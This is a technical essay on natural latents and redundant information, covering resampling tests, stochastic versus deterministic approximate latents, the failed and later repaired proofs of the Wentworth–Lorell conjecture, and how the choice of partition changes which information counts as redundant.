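Alice's guarantee depends on assumptions about Bob, and some of them matter more than others. If Bob's latent explains only part of the correlation, the guarantee weakens gradually. For example, if he knows only whether the train leaves before noon, two of the three shared bits remain unexplained. The bound then allows up to two bits of uncertainty about the departure time given his latent, and the actual uncertainty is two bits.

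The assumption that the two agents make the same predictions is much more fragile. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample with a channel that carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output equals the input, while Bob is almost certain that the channel is broken and the output is unrelated to the input. Each assigns the other's view a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰.

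Alice's and Bob's distributions are only about 50 bits apart by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of distance between probability distributions. Fifty heads in a row would give that much evidence that a coin has two heads rather than being fair. Alice's natural latent is the whole message, and Bob's is a constant. Each latent is natural to within about a billionth of a bit under its owner's beliefs, but the two differ by a million bits. This difference can grow exponentially with the distance between the distributions, so no useful general bound of the hoped-for kind exists.

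The example shows that "nearly the same predictions" has to mean something stricter than a small divergence, and the 2025 theorem does not provide a stricter condition. This may not matter much in practice. Alice and Bob disagree about whether there is anything to share, so it is reasonable for them to have different concepts, as one reader of the post argued. They could also settle their disagreement with a single comparison of the input and the output.

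The post offers a partial repair. If Alice and Bob both build their latents by randomly redrawing each chunk given the others, they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the channel. The post also proves a general bound for latents built this way, but the bound gets worse as the number of chunks grows.

Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same chunks. Suppose Alice treats each stranger's ticket as a chunk, but Bob puts the two departure times in one chunk and the two seat numbers in another. Bob's chunks are independent, so a constant is enough to mediate between them. He and Alice make identical predictions about everything printed on the tickets, but his latent contains nothing about departure times, so hers can't be translated into it. However, they need only one pair of chunks in common and may disagree about any other part of the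 world.

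## Testing for redundant information by resampling

The conditions for a natural latent let us check a candidate, such as the departure time on two train tickets, but they don't tell us how to find one. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth proposed a procedure that needs only the joint probabilities of the chunks:

1. Draw a starting value for every chunk from the joint distribution.
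2. Pick a chunk at random, discard its value, and draw a new one from its distribution given the current values of all the others.
3. Repeat step 2 many times.
4. Measure how much information the final values give about the starting values.

When a chunk loses its value, the other chunks can restore only the information they also contain. Information in only one chunk disappears as soon as step 2 picks that chunk.

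Wentworth illustrates this with human genomes. Suppose we have the genomes of 1,000 random people, discard one, and draw a replacement based on the other 999. At most positions, all 999 are the same, so the replacement almost certainly matches them. At a position where 10% of them have a particular mutation, the replacement has roughly a 10% chance of having it. If we keep doing this, we soon lose track of who had which mutation, but we keep the sequence that everybody shares and the approximate frequency of each mutation.

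The frequencies do change a little. After 1,000 redraws, about one per genome, a frequency of 10% typically shifts by about 1.3 percentage points. With a million genomes and a million redraws, it shifts by about 0.04 points. Population geneticists use nearly the same arithmetic for genetic drift, the random change in a mutation's frequency from one generation to the next.

### The same algorithm with the opposite aim

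Statisticians call step 2 Gibbs sampling. It belongs to a family of algorithms called Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draw samples from distributions too complicated to sample directly. The user starts from any state, repeats the step until the state no longer depends on the starting point, and treats the states after that as samples. Wentworth is looking for the information that survives from the start, which statisticians consider a nuisance. The connection is useful because many people have watched these algorithms run on large models and know roughly how they behave.

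If every combination of values is possible, repeated resampling brings a finite system toward the same distribution from any starting point, so in theory no information about the starting point survives. In practice, information can survive for a very long time, because the time needed to approach that distribution often grows exponentially with the number of variables.

For example, suppose ten people each write down the result of the same coin toss, each with a 10% chance of a mistake, and nobody keeps the coin. Nine of the records show heads. If we redraw one record at a time given the others, it takes about 2,000 redraws on average before most of the records show tails. With 100 people and 90 records showing heads, it takes about 5 × 10²³ redraws.

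### A coin and a stick

Information disappears much faster when there are only two chunks, such as a coin and one written record of it. If the record is always accurate, redrawing either from the other restores the same value every time. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each redraw copies the other value with a 10% chance of a mistake. This is equivalent to a 20% chance of ignoring the other value and tossing a fair coin, since the toss would match it half the time. Each redraw therefore multiplies the correlation with the original record by 0.8. After ten redraws, the correlation is about 0.11, so the newest value matches the original record only about 55% of the time. After 100 redraws, the correlation is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

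The other worked example in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* uses n measurements of a stick of length L. Each measurement has an independent error with standard deviation σ. In each round of resampling, we redraw the length given all the measurements, then redraw all the measurements given the new length.

The new length differs from the average of the old measurements by about σ/√n. The average of the new measurements then differs from the new length by about the same amount. These steps are independent and as likely to go up as down, so over T rounds the average drifts by about σ√(2T/n). If each measurement is accurate to about a millimetre, the typical drift is:

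| Rounds | 100 measurements | 10,000 measurements | 1,000,000 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 mm | 0.014 mm | 0.0014 mm |
| 100 | 1.4 mm | 0.14 mm | 0.014 mm |
| 10,000 | 14 mm | 1.4 mm | 0.14 mm |
| 1,000,000 | 140 mm | 14 mm | 1.4 mm |

With 10,000 measurements, the average after 100 rounds is still a better guide to the original length than a single measurement, but after a million rounds it is much worse.

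Wentworth concludes that all the information is gone once the number of rounds far exceeds the number of measurements. This is true of the fine detail, but rough information lasts longer. If sticks typically vary in length by about 20 centimetres, the drift would take around 200 million rounds to become that large.

### Why the order of the limits matters

The table shows why the procedure is difficult to turn into a definition. For any fixed number of rounds, the drift vanishes as the number of measurements grows, so an infinite set of measurements would preserve the length perfectly. But if we fix the number of measurements and keep adding rounds, the drift grows until no information about the length is left. With infinitely many measurements and rounds, either all of the information about the length or none of it could survive, depending on which limit we take first.

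Wentworth acknowledges this problem and says he will mostly ignore it, "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later". In practice, he advises looking for information that survives for a long time. This is sensible, but it means that whether information in a finite system counts as redundant depends on how many rounds of resampling we require it to survive, which could be 100 or a million.

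Information can also survive resampling one chunk at a time with less redundancy than the gear has. On the street of fences, every colour survives indefinitely, although no owner sees more than two. In a row of coins guaranteed to show an even number of heads, the result of every toss survives, because the other coins always determine the one we redraw.

Redrawing several chunks at once makes the test stricter. If we discard two neighbours' views of the fence between them, we lose its colour. But we could discard half the patches of a gear and still recover its rotation speed from the rest.

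### Leon Lang's objections

Leon Lang, commenting on *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, pointed out that an infinite system may preserve infinitely much information, and then there is no reason to expect a small summary. For example, an infinitely long street of fences preserves infinitely many colours. An infinite set of stick measurements preserves only one number, but that number has endless decimal places, so a summary's size is better measured in numbers than in bits. Resampling alone doesn't guarantee a small summary by this standard, because the size depends on the system.

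Lang also objected that the post assumes a summary of the surviving information without showing how to obtain it. We can define the summary formally by giving two starting states the same summary if they lead to the same probabilities for the final state. But to calculate it directly, we would have to follow the process from every possible starting state.

In *Maxent and Abstractions*, a follow-up from May 2022, Wentworth argues that the summary should be roughly a sum of local terms, like the total energy of a system. This would make the summary much easier to calculate, but his argument assumes that it is small, which Lang wanted to see demonstrated. Wentworth also concedes there that once approximations are allowed, resampling may not pick out the same information that survives over long distances.

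Lang also asked what it means to resample part of the physical world. Lang suggested that an observer measures every patch, forgets one of the measurements, predicts it from the others, and draws a value from that prediction. This seems to be the right reading, since Wentworth defines resampling using "my original probability distribution". But resampling is then an operation on the observer's beliefs rather than on the gear itself, so the result could depend on who the observer is.

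Wentworth's remark that everything takes place in a "God's eye" model does not explain where the model's probabilities come from. He partly answers this on AXRP, when Filan asks how anyone could be uncertain in a deterministic universe. Wentworth replies that many different states of the world produce the same observation. For example, an observer with a ruler can't tell whether a billiard ball is in one place or a nanometre to the side. Each collision roughly doubles the uncertainty about a ball's direction, so the observer soon has no idea where the balls are.

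This suggests that observers will mostly be ignorant of the same things. If the uncertainty doubles with every collision, measuring a thousand times more precisely lets an observer predict only about ten more collisions. Two people with very different instruments would soon have equally little idea of where the balls are, and could agree on how to resample them.

The reply works less well for the genomes. Another reader of the post asked which probability distribution the genome example uses, and the result depends heavily on the answer. To a geneticist who already knows the exact frequency of every mutation, the genomes of unrelated people are practically independent. Looking at 999 of them would not help her predict the next, so nothing about the starting genomes would survive resampling. The genomes share information only for someone who is still learning what human genomes are like. One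 could instead use the beliefs an observer had before seeing any genomes, but two observers might have started with different beliefs.

### Redrawing every chunk once

*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (2024) avoids the need for an infinite system or a chosen number of rounds by redrawing each chunk only once. It redraws all the chunks simultaneously, each given the original values of the others, and uses the complete set of new values, written X′, as the latent. If X₋ᵢ stands for all the chunks except Xᵢ, the definition is

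P(X′ = x′ | X = x) = ∏ᵢ P(Xᵢ = x′ᵢ | X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ).

For the two strangers' train tickets, we redraw each ticket from the other. Both new tickets keep the departure time and get random seat numbers. X′ therefore consists of the departure time, which is the natural latent, and two seat numbers that carry no information about the real seats. X′ is a stochastic natural latent, like the one Alice made by adding a private coin toss to the departure time.

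The post's example uses three batches of 500 rolls of a biased die. To redraw the first batch, we draw a possible bias given the 1,000 rolls in the other two batches and then generate 500 new rolls with that bias. We do the same for each of the other batches, drawing a new bias each time. The 1,500 new rolls are the latent. We can use them to estimate the die's bias, but not to recover the order of the original rolls.

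In both examples, the chunks contain some shared information and some private noise. Redrawing a chunk from the others keeps the shared information and replaces the noise. Redrawing a latent is a different operation. Lorell (2025) explains in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* that a theorem about redrawing latents, which appeared in 2025, was flawed.

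### Why redundancy is enough

A latent normally has to pass tests for both mediation and redundancy, but X′ needs only the redundancy test because its mediation error can't be larger than its redundancy error.

To see why, consider how much Xᵢ and X′ together reveal about the other chunks. The total is the same whichever we learn first, so

I(Xᵢ;X₋ᵢ) + I(X′;X₋ᵢ|Xᵢ) = I(X′;X₋ᵢ) + I(Xᵢ;X₋ᵢ|X′).

On the left we learn Xᵢ first, so the second term is what X′ adds. This is the redundancy error, the number of bits about the latent that the other chunks would provide beyond what Xᵢ provides. On the right we learn X′ first, so the second term is what Xᵢ adds. This is the mediation error, the correlation between Xᵢ and the other chunks that the latent doesn't explain.

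X′ includes a redrawn version of Xᵢ, sampled from the distribution of Xᵢ given the other chunks. This version contains exactly as much information about the other chunks as Xᵢ does, so X′ contains at least that much. The first term on the right is therefore at least as large as the first term on the left, so the second term on the right is no larger than the second term on the left.

For the coin and its unreliable record, X′ has a redundancy error of 0.21 bits and a mediation error of 0.09 bits. Wyner's hidden bit, of which the coin and the record are both unreliable copies, has a redundancy error of 0.17 bits and a mediation error of zero. So X′ is not necessarily the best latent.

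### Competitive optimality

The 2024 post gives a weaker guarantee, called *competitive optimality*. The best latent is hard to calculate, partly because reducing one error can increase the other. But if any latent over three or more chunks is approximately natural, X′ is too, with errors at most a fixed multiple of that latent's.

The proof starts from an approximately natural latent Λ. Since Λ captures nearly everything the chunks have in common, it contains nearly all the information that the chunks give about X′. Any one chunk gives nearly all the information that the chunks give about Λ, so it also gives nearly all the information they give about X′. X′ is therefore strongly redundant, and its mediation error is then small as well.

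Each step adds some error, and the final bound is a weighted sum of the two errors of Λ, with weights nine and seven. The post calls these numbers "unaesthetic" and invites readers to improve on them. The proof doesn't cover systems with only two chunks, but the post says that a version for them probably exists and would give better bounds.

The guarantee is most useful when X′ has a large redundancy error, because every other latent must then have substantial errors too. Trial and error can't show this, since failing to find a natural latent might only mean that nobody has thought of the right one.

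### A numerical check

The post tests the construction on its 24 noisy measurements of one quantity, using the quantity itself as a known latent to compare with. The program that calculates X′ receives only the correlations between the measurements, and the results in bits are:

| Error | Known latent | X′ |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Strong redundancy | 2.139 | 2.131 |
| Weak redundancy | 0.030 | 0.030 |

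X′ matches the known latent almost exactly and has a slightly smaller strong redundancy error. This is encouraging, but it is an easy test of the theorem, because the known latent's error of 2.139 bits gives an upper bound of about 15 bits or more on the error of X′.

The result also rules out any latent for these measurements whose mediation and redundancy errors are both below about 0.13 bits, because such a latent would have forced the error of X′ below 2.13 bits. Strong redundancy therefore fails because of the 24 chunks themselves, and choosing a different latent wouldn't fix it. Grouping the measurements into three batches of eight would reduce the known latent's redundancy error to about 0.78 bits.

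Calculating X′ requires the full joint distribution of the chunks, which researchers rarely have for a complicated system. When a reader asked about finding natural latents inside Llama, a large language model, one of the post's two authors replied that researchers would typically find a candidate another way and then check whether it meets the conditions. He had previously seen calculating latents from scratch as the main use, but now expected it to matter mostly for ruling out better latents, for example when designing an artificial environment whose natural latents are known in advance.

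## Redundancy when the copies are noisy

If the written record of a coin flip is wrong even once in 200 flips, the coin and the record have no common part. The redundancy criterion is therefore useful only if it has an approximate version in which a small amount of noise changes the result only slightly.

### Approximate latents and a foggy mirror

Let X and Y be two chunks. A latent Λ is a stochastic natural latent with error ε if

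I(X;Λ|Y) ≤ ε, I(Y;Λ|X) ≤ ε and I(X;Y|Λ) ≤ ε.

The first two conditions mean that someone who has seen one chunk would learn almost nothing more about Λ from the other. The third is mediation. A deterministic natural latent must satisfy the same mediation condition, along with H(Λ|X) ≤ ε and H(Λ|Y) ≤ ε. Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, because after Y is seen, X can't reveal more about Λ than is still uncertain.

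Suppose your breath fogs the bathroom mirror and you get goose pimples exactly when the room is below 20°C, and the temperature is equally likely to be any whole number from 15 to 24. Checking your skin tells you nothing more about the mirror if you already know the temperature, and nothing more about the temperature if you have already seen the mirror. The temperature is therefore an exact stochastic natural latent. But a foggy mirror still leaves five possible temperatures, so the temperature fails the deterministic test by log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Whether the room is below 20°C passes both the stochastic and deterministic tests exactly.

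If the goose pimples start only below 19°C, the two signs disagree on one morning in ten, and the temperature has redundancy errors of 0.36 and 0.39 bits. "Below 19°C" does slightly better, even by the stricter deterministic test. Your skin shows with certainty whether it is below 19°C, the mirror leaves 0.36 bits of uncertainty, and "below 19°C" explains all the correlation between the two signs.

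Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that such a replacement always exists with a limited increase in error. If a pair of chunks has a stochastic natural latent with error ε, it should also have a deterministic one with an error of perhaps 2ε or 3ε. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof. Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, since one only has to find three variables each of which mediates between the other two, while deterministic latents have simpler mathematics. The conjecture also matters for the criterion itself, because if it were false, two noisy chunks could have an excellent stochastic latent even though an observer could read no definite fact from either one.

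### Copying one chunk or ignoring both

Alfred Harwood, who worked on the conjecture with Jeremy Gillen, pointed out that some deterministic latents can be built for any two chunks X and Y. A constant has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is I(X;Y). A copy of X explains all the correlation and can be read from X, so its only error is H(X|Y), the uncertainty about X left after seeing Y. Likewise, the only error of a copy of Y is H(Y|X). The best deterministic latent therefore has an error no larger than the smallest of I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X).

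For the coin and a record that is wrong 10% of the time, these are 0.531, 0.469 and 0.469 bits, so copying is slightly better than using a constant. The best stochastic latent that Gillen and Harwood found for such pairs is a hidden bit that explains most of the correlation but not all of it. The totals of the three errors, in bits, are:

| Chance that the record is wrong | Copy of the coin | Constant | Best stochastic latent found |
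|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.286 | 0.714 | 0.198 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.269 |
| 11% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.275 |
| 25% | 0.811 | 0.189 | 0.189 |

The deterministic latent does worst relative to the stochastic latent at an error rate of 11%, where its total error is still only about 1.82 times as large. At that rate, copying the coin and ignoring it are equally bad. Gillen and Harwood searched extensively among chunks with two or three possible values and found no higher ratio, which was decent evidence for the conjecture.

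Their bound can't prove the conjecture in general. The two strangers' train tickets share a departure time worth three bits, and each has a seat number worth six bits that the other doesn't show. Using a constant as the latent leaves three bits of correlation unexplained, and using a copy of one ticket adds six bits of irrelevant detail, but using the departure time gives no error. The bound is good for chunks that are nearly identical or nearly independent. Patches of a gear are neither, because they share a rotation speed and each has a great deal of private detail.

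### Thermometers that never quite agree

How small the errors can be depends on a rule that *approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) derives for any latent over any two chunks:

I(X;Λ|Y) + I(Y;Λ|X) = I(X,Y;Λ) − I(X;Y) + I(X;Y|Λ).

The left-hand side is the total redundancy error. The right-hand side is the information in the latent beyond what the chunks share, plus the correlation the latent leaves unexplained. The rule follows from writing the first term on the left as I(X,Y;Λ) − I(Y;Λ) and the second as I(Y;Λ) + I(X;Y|Λ) − I(X;Y), since I(Y;Λ) cancels in the sum.

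An exact mediator explains all the correlation between the measurements, so its total redundancy error is at least Wyner's common information minus the mutual information. For normally distributed measurements with correlation ρ, this difference is log₂(1 + ρ) bits. If this minimum error is split equally between the two measurements, each has an error of ½ log₂(1 + ρ), which rises towards half a bit as ρ approaches 1.

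Two thermometers in the same bath illustrate this apparent paradox. A second thermometer as accurate as the first halves the variance of your estimate of the temperature, which adds half a bit of information whether the thermometers are accurate to a degree or to a thousandth of a degree. The same holds for two long runs of rolls of a biased die, because the second run always doubles the data.

Letting the latent explain a little less reduces the redundancy errors. But if the thermometers are very highly correlated, at least one of the three errors is always 0.2 bits or more. So a limit such as 0.01 bits would exclude every pair of good thermometers, however accurate.

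It seems more sensible to judge the error as a fraction of the shared information. Two thermometers with a correlation of 0.9999 share about 6.1 bits, so an error of 0.2 bits is about 3%. As the thermometers improve, the shared information grows without limit while the error stays bounded. By this standard, the criterion does degrade gradually as the copies get noisier.

If the two readings are exactly equal, the error drops from 0.2 bits to zero, because either reading can serve as the latent. *approximate natural latents have exact prices* suggests this may be part of why language and the genetic code use discrete symbols. That is speculative, but a person copying a page can correct a smudged letter completely, whereas someone copying the length of a stick passes on a slightly different length each time.

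### The proof that failed

In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof of their conjecture with a constant of nine, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". They first replaced the value of Λ with a new one drawn using only X. Given X, Y carries no further information about the new value, so one redundancy condition holds exactly. They argued that the other errors grow only by a limited factor. They then took the best latents of this type and merged values that could occur with the same X, until X determined the latent.

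Gillen and Harwood set out to improve the constant. After about 20 hours on the proof, they found that redrawing the latent can increase its error by far more than the proof allowed. In their first counterexample the error grew more than tenfold, and in later ones the increase had no upper limit.

The mistake was in how the proof approximated Kullback–Leibler divergence, its measure of error, with a simpler formula based on the squared differences between the square roots of probabilities. The formula is accurate when the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1. Wentworth and Lorell tried to make it accurate by scaling both probabilities down until the difference between them was negligible. But scaling 0.2 and 0.1 down to 0.0002 and 0.0001 leaves their ratio at 2, so the formula's relative error stays the same.

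An example from a railway station shows why redrawing fails. Suppose a train is cancelled on one day in a million and leaves from a different platform on another day in a million. A warning light comes on in both cases, but the notice board shows only cancellations. Let Λ be whether the train is cancelled. The board determines Λ exactly. The light leaves one bit of uncertainty about Λ when it is on, which happens on two days in a million, so the redundancy error is two millionths of a bit.

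We now redraw Λ from the light. When the light is on, a coin toss decides whether the new value is "cancelled". On about one day in two million, the board shows a normal service but the new value is "cancelled". For somebody who has seen only the board, this is a surprise of about 21 bits. The average error rises to 0.00001 bits, five times what it was. If the two unusual events each happen once in a trillion days, redrawing raises the error tenfold, and rarer events make the increase larger.

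Wentworth and Lorell checked the counterexamples and at one point thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal for a large part of their theory. On 31 October 2025, Lorell repaired the redrawing step in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* by measuring errors differently. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between distributions P and Q compares each with their average M:

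JS(P,Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It equals the number of bits that one draw gives about which of the two distributions it came from, if each was equally likely to be used. It can therefore never exceed one bit, and a rare event can't contribute a surprise of 21 bits. In the station example, redrawing the latent now makes the error about 10% smaller, however rare the two events are.

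The square root of this divergence also behaves like a distance, so the direct distance between two distributions is at most the total length of any path between them. Lorell bounds the new mediation error using a path from the redrawn latent back to the original, then to a version that mediates exactly, and then to the redrawn form of that version. The first and last steps are each at most √ε₁, where ε₁ is the original error in recovering Λ from X alone, and the middle step is √ε_med. The new mediation error is therefore at most (2√ε₁ + √ε_med)². A similar path bounds the remaining redundancy error, and both new errors are at most five times the sum of the three original errors.

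The new measure can be small even when the leftover entropy is large. Suppose a latent is a message a million bits long, and one time in a thousand one of the chunks is visibly missing its copy. The leftover entropy is 1,000 bits, but the Jensen–Shannon error is only about a thousandth of a bit, because it depends on how often the copy is missing and hardly at all on how much information is lost. The repair therefore left the original conjecture, which is about leftover entropy, unproved.

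### The proof that worked

In August 2026, Lorell proved that for any two chunks with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent whose three errors add up to at most 1,771 times the sum of the three errors of any stochastic latent. Lorell had worked for about a month with language models, which wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

A computer can check that a proof is valid, but people still have to make sure it proves the intended statement. Another researcher had written the conjecture in Lean by hand before Lorell published the proof. With a little extra code, Lorell's proof also established that version.

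Further work with language models reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96. Another Lean proof shows that it can't be below about 1.95, a little more than the 1.82 that Gillen and Harwood had found. A separate proof, made mainly with GPT 5.6, covers any number of chunks, with a constant that depends on their number. It applies to strong redundancy, weak redundancy and everything in between.

So if two noisy chunks have a good enough stochastic latent, they also have a deterministic latent, a variable that either chunk nearly determines and that explains nearly all their correlation. This removes the worry behind the conjecture, at least when the errors are tiny. The theorem's constant, 96, is too large for the bound to be informative at ordinary noise levels. For two yes-or-no chunks, the better of copying one chunk and using a constant as the latent always has an error of at most half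 a bit, so the theorem improves on this only if the stochastic errors add up to less than about 0.005 bits. For two very good thermometers with finely rounded readings, the best stochastic latent has a total error of about 0.62 bits, and the theorem guarantees only that some deterministic latent has a total error of at most about 60 bits. A constant near two would reduce that bound to about 1.2 bits, which would be useful.

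The proof also doesn't show how to construct the deterministic latent. One natural way is to round the stochastic latent. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* does this with the bias of a die, taking it only "to reasonable precision". Finer rounding explains more of the correlation between two runs of rolls but makes the value harder to recover from either run. No known rule for choosing the precision provably works for every pair of chunks.

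The theorem adds the errors together, and it can't be strengthened to guarantee a deterministic latent with no more mediation error than the stochastic one and only slightly more redundancy error. The coin and its record are a counterexample. A stochastic latent that shows the coin 1% of the time and is otherwise blank explains 1% of the correlation and has a redundancy error of 0.0047 bits. A constant explains none of the correlation, so it has more mediation error and doesn't qualify. Any other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, which is 100 times as much as the stochastic latent has. But if we allow 0.0053 bits more mediation error, the constant qualifies, and it has no redundancy error.

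### Observers with slightly different beliefs

All these results assume that observers agree on one probability distribution. The criterion is more fragile when noise also affects what observers believe. In the million-bit channel example from *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Alice trusts the channel and uses the whole message as her latent, while Bob thinks the channel is broken and uses a constant. Yet the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their beliefs is only about 50 bits.

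Each latent looks nearly perfect to its owner because the errors are averages, and an average can stay small despite a very large loss in a case the owner considers almost impossible.

Under Jensen–Shannon divergence, Alice's and Bob's beliefs are almost the maximum of one bit apart, because a single look at the input and output would show which of them was right. But requiring this divergence to be small doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose Carol thinks the channel has a one in 1,000 chance of working, and Bob is now certain that it is broken. Their beliefs are only about 0.0005 bits apart, but Bob's constant fails to explain about 1,000 bits of the correlation that Carol expects.

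A better latent for Alice and Bob is the message if it gets through and a blank if it doesn't. Given either the input or the output, the only uncertainty left about this latent is whether the message got through, which is at most one bit. The latent is therefore natural to within one bit whatever the probability p that the channel works, and almost exactly natural for both Alice and Bob. At p = ½, by contrast, the whole message and the constant each have an error of about half a million bits. One reader of the 2024 post suggested that people already think this way, keeping a separate set of concepts and a probability for each hypothesis.

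*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) proves more generally that if a latent remains natural however one weights several distributions, it is also natural under each of them. The theorem came from asking what makes the redness of a marker and the redness of a car the same thing. For Alice and Bob, it favours the latent that can be either a message or a blank over the one that each would choose alone.

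But a latent of this kind protects them only against hypotheses they have thought to include. When a reader asked about a human and an AI updating on new information, one of the authors replied that Wentworth and Lorell had no general guarantee for observers who agree only approximately. A version of the theory based on Solomonoff induction, which assigns probabilities using the lengths of computer programs, avoids this problem "to some extent".

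## Dependence on how the system is divided

Whether information in a system is redundant depends on the *partition*, which is the choice of how to divide the system into chunks. Information that every chunk contains under one partition may be in only one chunk under another.

### A thousand rolls of a die

Suppose somebody rolls a biased die 1,000 times, and we start out thinking every possible bias is equally likely. The rolls together give about 17.7 bits of information about the bias. Any 999 of them give all but about 0.004 bits of that, so the bias is weakly redundant. But a single roll gives only half a bit, so the bias is far from strongly redundant.

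Grouping the rolls into batches changes the result, although the rolls and their probabilities stay the same:

| Rolls in each chunk | Number of chunks | Information one chunk gives about the bias (bits) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 3% |
| 10 | 100 | 3.2 | 18% |
| 100 | 10 | 9.7 | 55% |
| 500 | 2 | 15.2 | 86% |

A batch of 500 leaves out 2.5 bits, or half a bit for each of the five independent numbers that describe a six-sided die's bias.

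Wentworth and Lorell include the die among their examples of natural latents, although their definition requires strong redundancy, which single rolls don't have. They recommend grouping the rolls into two batches of 500 to get better error bounds, but their definition makes some grouping of this kind necessary.

If all 1,000 rolls form one chunk, the criterion becomes meaningless, because every detail of the rolls, including their order, can be recovered from the only chunk and so counts as redundant. Copying has a similar effect. If we add the result of the first roll to the second batch, that result becomes redundant too, because both batches contain it. A sensible partition therefore needs at least two chunks, and no part of the system should belong to more than one.

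### The tide in a harbour

Even a partition that follows both rules can hide redundant information. Suppose we measure the height of the water at 1,024 points along a harbour wall. The tide moves the average height up or down by about a metre, and waves make the height at each point differ from the average by about 20 centimetres, independently of the other points. Any stretch of 128 points gives the average to within about two centimetres. If the tide and the waves are normally distributed, any two such stretches share about 5.3 bits of information.

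A Fourier transform rewrites the 1,024 heights as 1,024 other numbers. The first is the average height,

a₀ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₂₄) / 1,024,

and the rest are the sizes of regular waves of various lengths that add up to the observed pattern. The transform loses nothing, since we can calculate every height from the new numbers.

But if we treat each new number as a chunk, only one chunk, a₀, contains the average height. The other 1,023 give no information about it, so we can't restore it if we discard a₀. In this example, the new numbers are all independent of one another, so a constant is a natural latent. The water and the probabilities are the same as before, but the tide is redundant only under the original description.

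### Whether the chunks already contain the answer

Leon Lang raised a related objection in a comment on *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, crediting the idea to Erik Jenner. If each chunk is a pencil, the chunks unsurprisingly share information about pencils. But a pencil is "already a high-level object", so someone had to pick out the pencils before the analysis could begin.

If we instead divide a classroom into one-centimetre cubes, perhaps one cube in 100,000 contains any part of a pencil, and hardly any would show that pencils have graphite cores. The post describes recognising pencils as a kind of object as a clustering problem, to which a version of the idea for non-local models should apply. But clustering requires an existing list of objects to sort into kinds.

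The gear has a milder form of the same problem, because we have to know roughly where the gear is before we can divide it into patches.

Wentworth's reply has three parts. First, the local structure of physics strongly favours some ways of dividing the world. It would make little sense to use variables that mix the states of five distant places, and an animal's senses don't normally deliver information mixed that way. Second, once the places are fixed, it doesn't matter how we describe each one. Third, we can resample small groups of variables together, so that a fact shared by only two or three of them doesn't count as redundant.

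Reversibly relabelling a chunk X₁, such as by converting its temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit, changes neither its mutual information with another chunk X₂ nor the redundancy. If f is the relabelling, then I(f(X₁);X₂) = I(X₁;X₂).

The third part helps with transformations that mix a few chunks, but only if the information is in many places. Suppose three notebooks each record the same coin toss. If we discard any two, we can restore them from the one that remains. If we instead replace the second notebook with one that records whether the first two agreed, we can still reconstruct the original notebooks from the new ones. But the new second notebook always contains "yes", so only the first and third record the toss, and discarding both loses it. Mixing the patches of a million-patch gear in pairs does much less harm, because each of the half-million pairs still determines the rotation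 speed.

However, small mixtures can add up to large ones. The fast Fourier transform processes the 1,024 heights in ten rounds, each combining the numbers only two at a time, and at the end one number contains the tide. Some of these pairs are far apart on the wall, but repeatedly swapping neighbours could bring them together. Wentworth's reply therefore also needs a limit on how many local steps a change of description may involve.

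Physicists also accept some descriptions that mix distant parts. The positions of two stars orbiting each other share information about where the pair is in the galaxy. An astronomer can equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the separation between the stars, and knowing one of these gives no information about the other. We need a further reason to treat the first description as the right one for finding redundancy.

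### Taking space and time as given

The simplest response is to accept space and time as part of the theory, so that chunks are regions of space, periods of time, or both. This excludes dividing the system into Fourier components, and roughly matches how people already think about gears and harbours.

Dividing the system into regions could be justified on the grounds that each region directly affects only its neighbours. But when the waves are gentle, the regular waves in the Fourier description don't affect one another at all, so a preference for variables with the fewest interactions would favour that description, which hides the tide. Regions have the advantage only once the waves are steep enough to break, because the regular waves then affect one another.

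The appeal to the senses also only partly succeeds. Each point on the retina receives light from a small part of the scene, which suits a division by place. But different places in the inner ear respond to different frequencies, so the signals it sends to the brain are closer to the numbers in a Fourier transform.

Some concepts have no obvious location. One reader of *Abstractions as Redundant Information* gave the examples "it is nighttime" and "illegal". Nighttime is manageable because it can be inferred from nearly any patch of sky, but illegal parking can't be inferred from any part of the parked car.

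Dividing a system by space or time also leaves the size of the chunks open. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a process observed at two moments, where some features last and the rest have become random by the second moment. The lasting features are then an approximate natural latent, but which features last depends on the interval. Two photographs of a town square taken a second apart share the positions of the pedestrians. Photographs taken an hour apart share the parked cars but not the pedestrians, and those taken a century apart may share only the buildings.

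This seems more like an advantage than a defect, because pedestrians, parked cars and buildings are all useful concepts. But it means that an abstraction is natural only relative to a scale, so two observers who work at different scales may not share it.

### Searching for the partition

We could look for a partition that produces good latents instead of assuming one. Without restrictions, the search would be too easy, because we could create redundancy by copying. For example, given an unrelated coin toss and die roll, we could put the toss in both chunks and the roll in only one.

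Quantum mechanics divides a system into parts that can't overlap. It represents the system's state as a vector in a *Hilbert space*, which has one dimension for each of the system's basic states. A qubit, the simplest quantum system, has a two-dimensional space, and a pair of qubits has a space with 2 × 2 = 4 dimensions. Dividing a system means writing its Hilbert space as a product of smaller ones, H = H_A ⊗ H_B, so the same part of the system can't belong to both factors. However, a four-dimensional space can be divided into two qubits in infinitely many ways, and a state in which the qubits are strongly correlated under one division can have no correlation under another.

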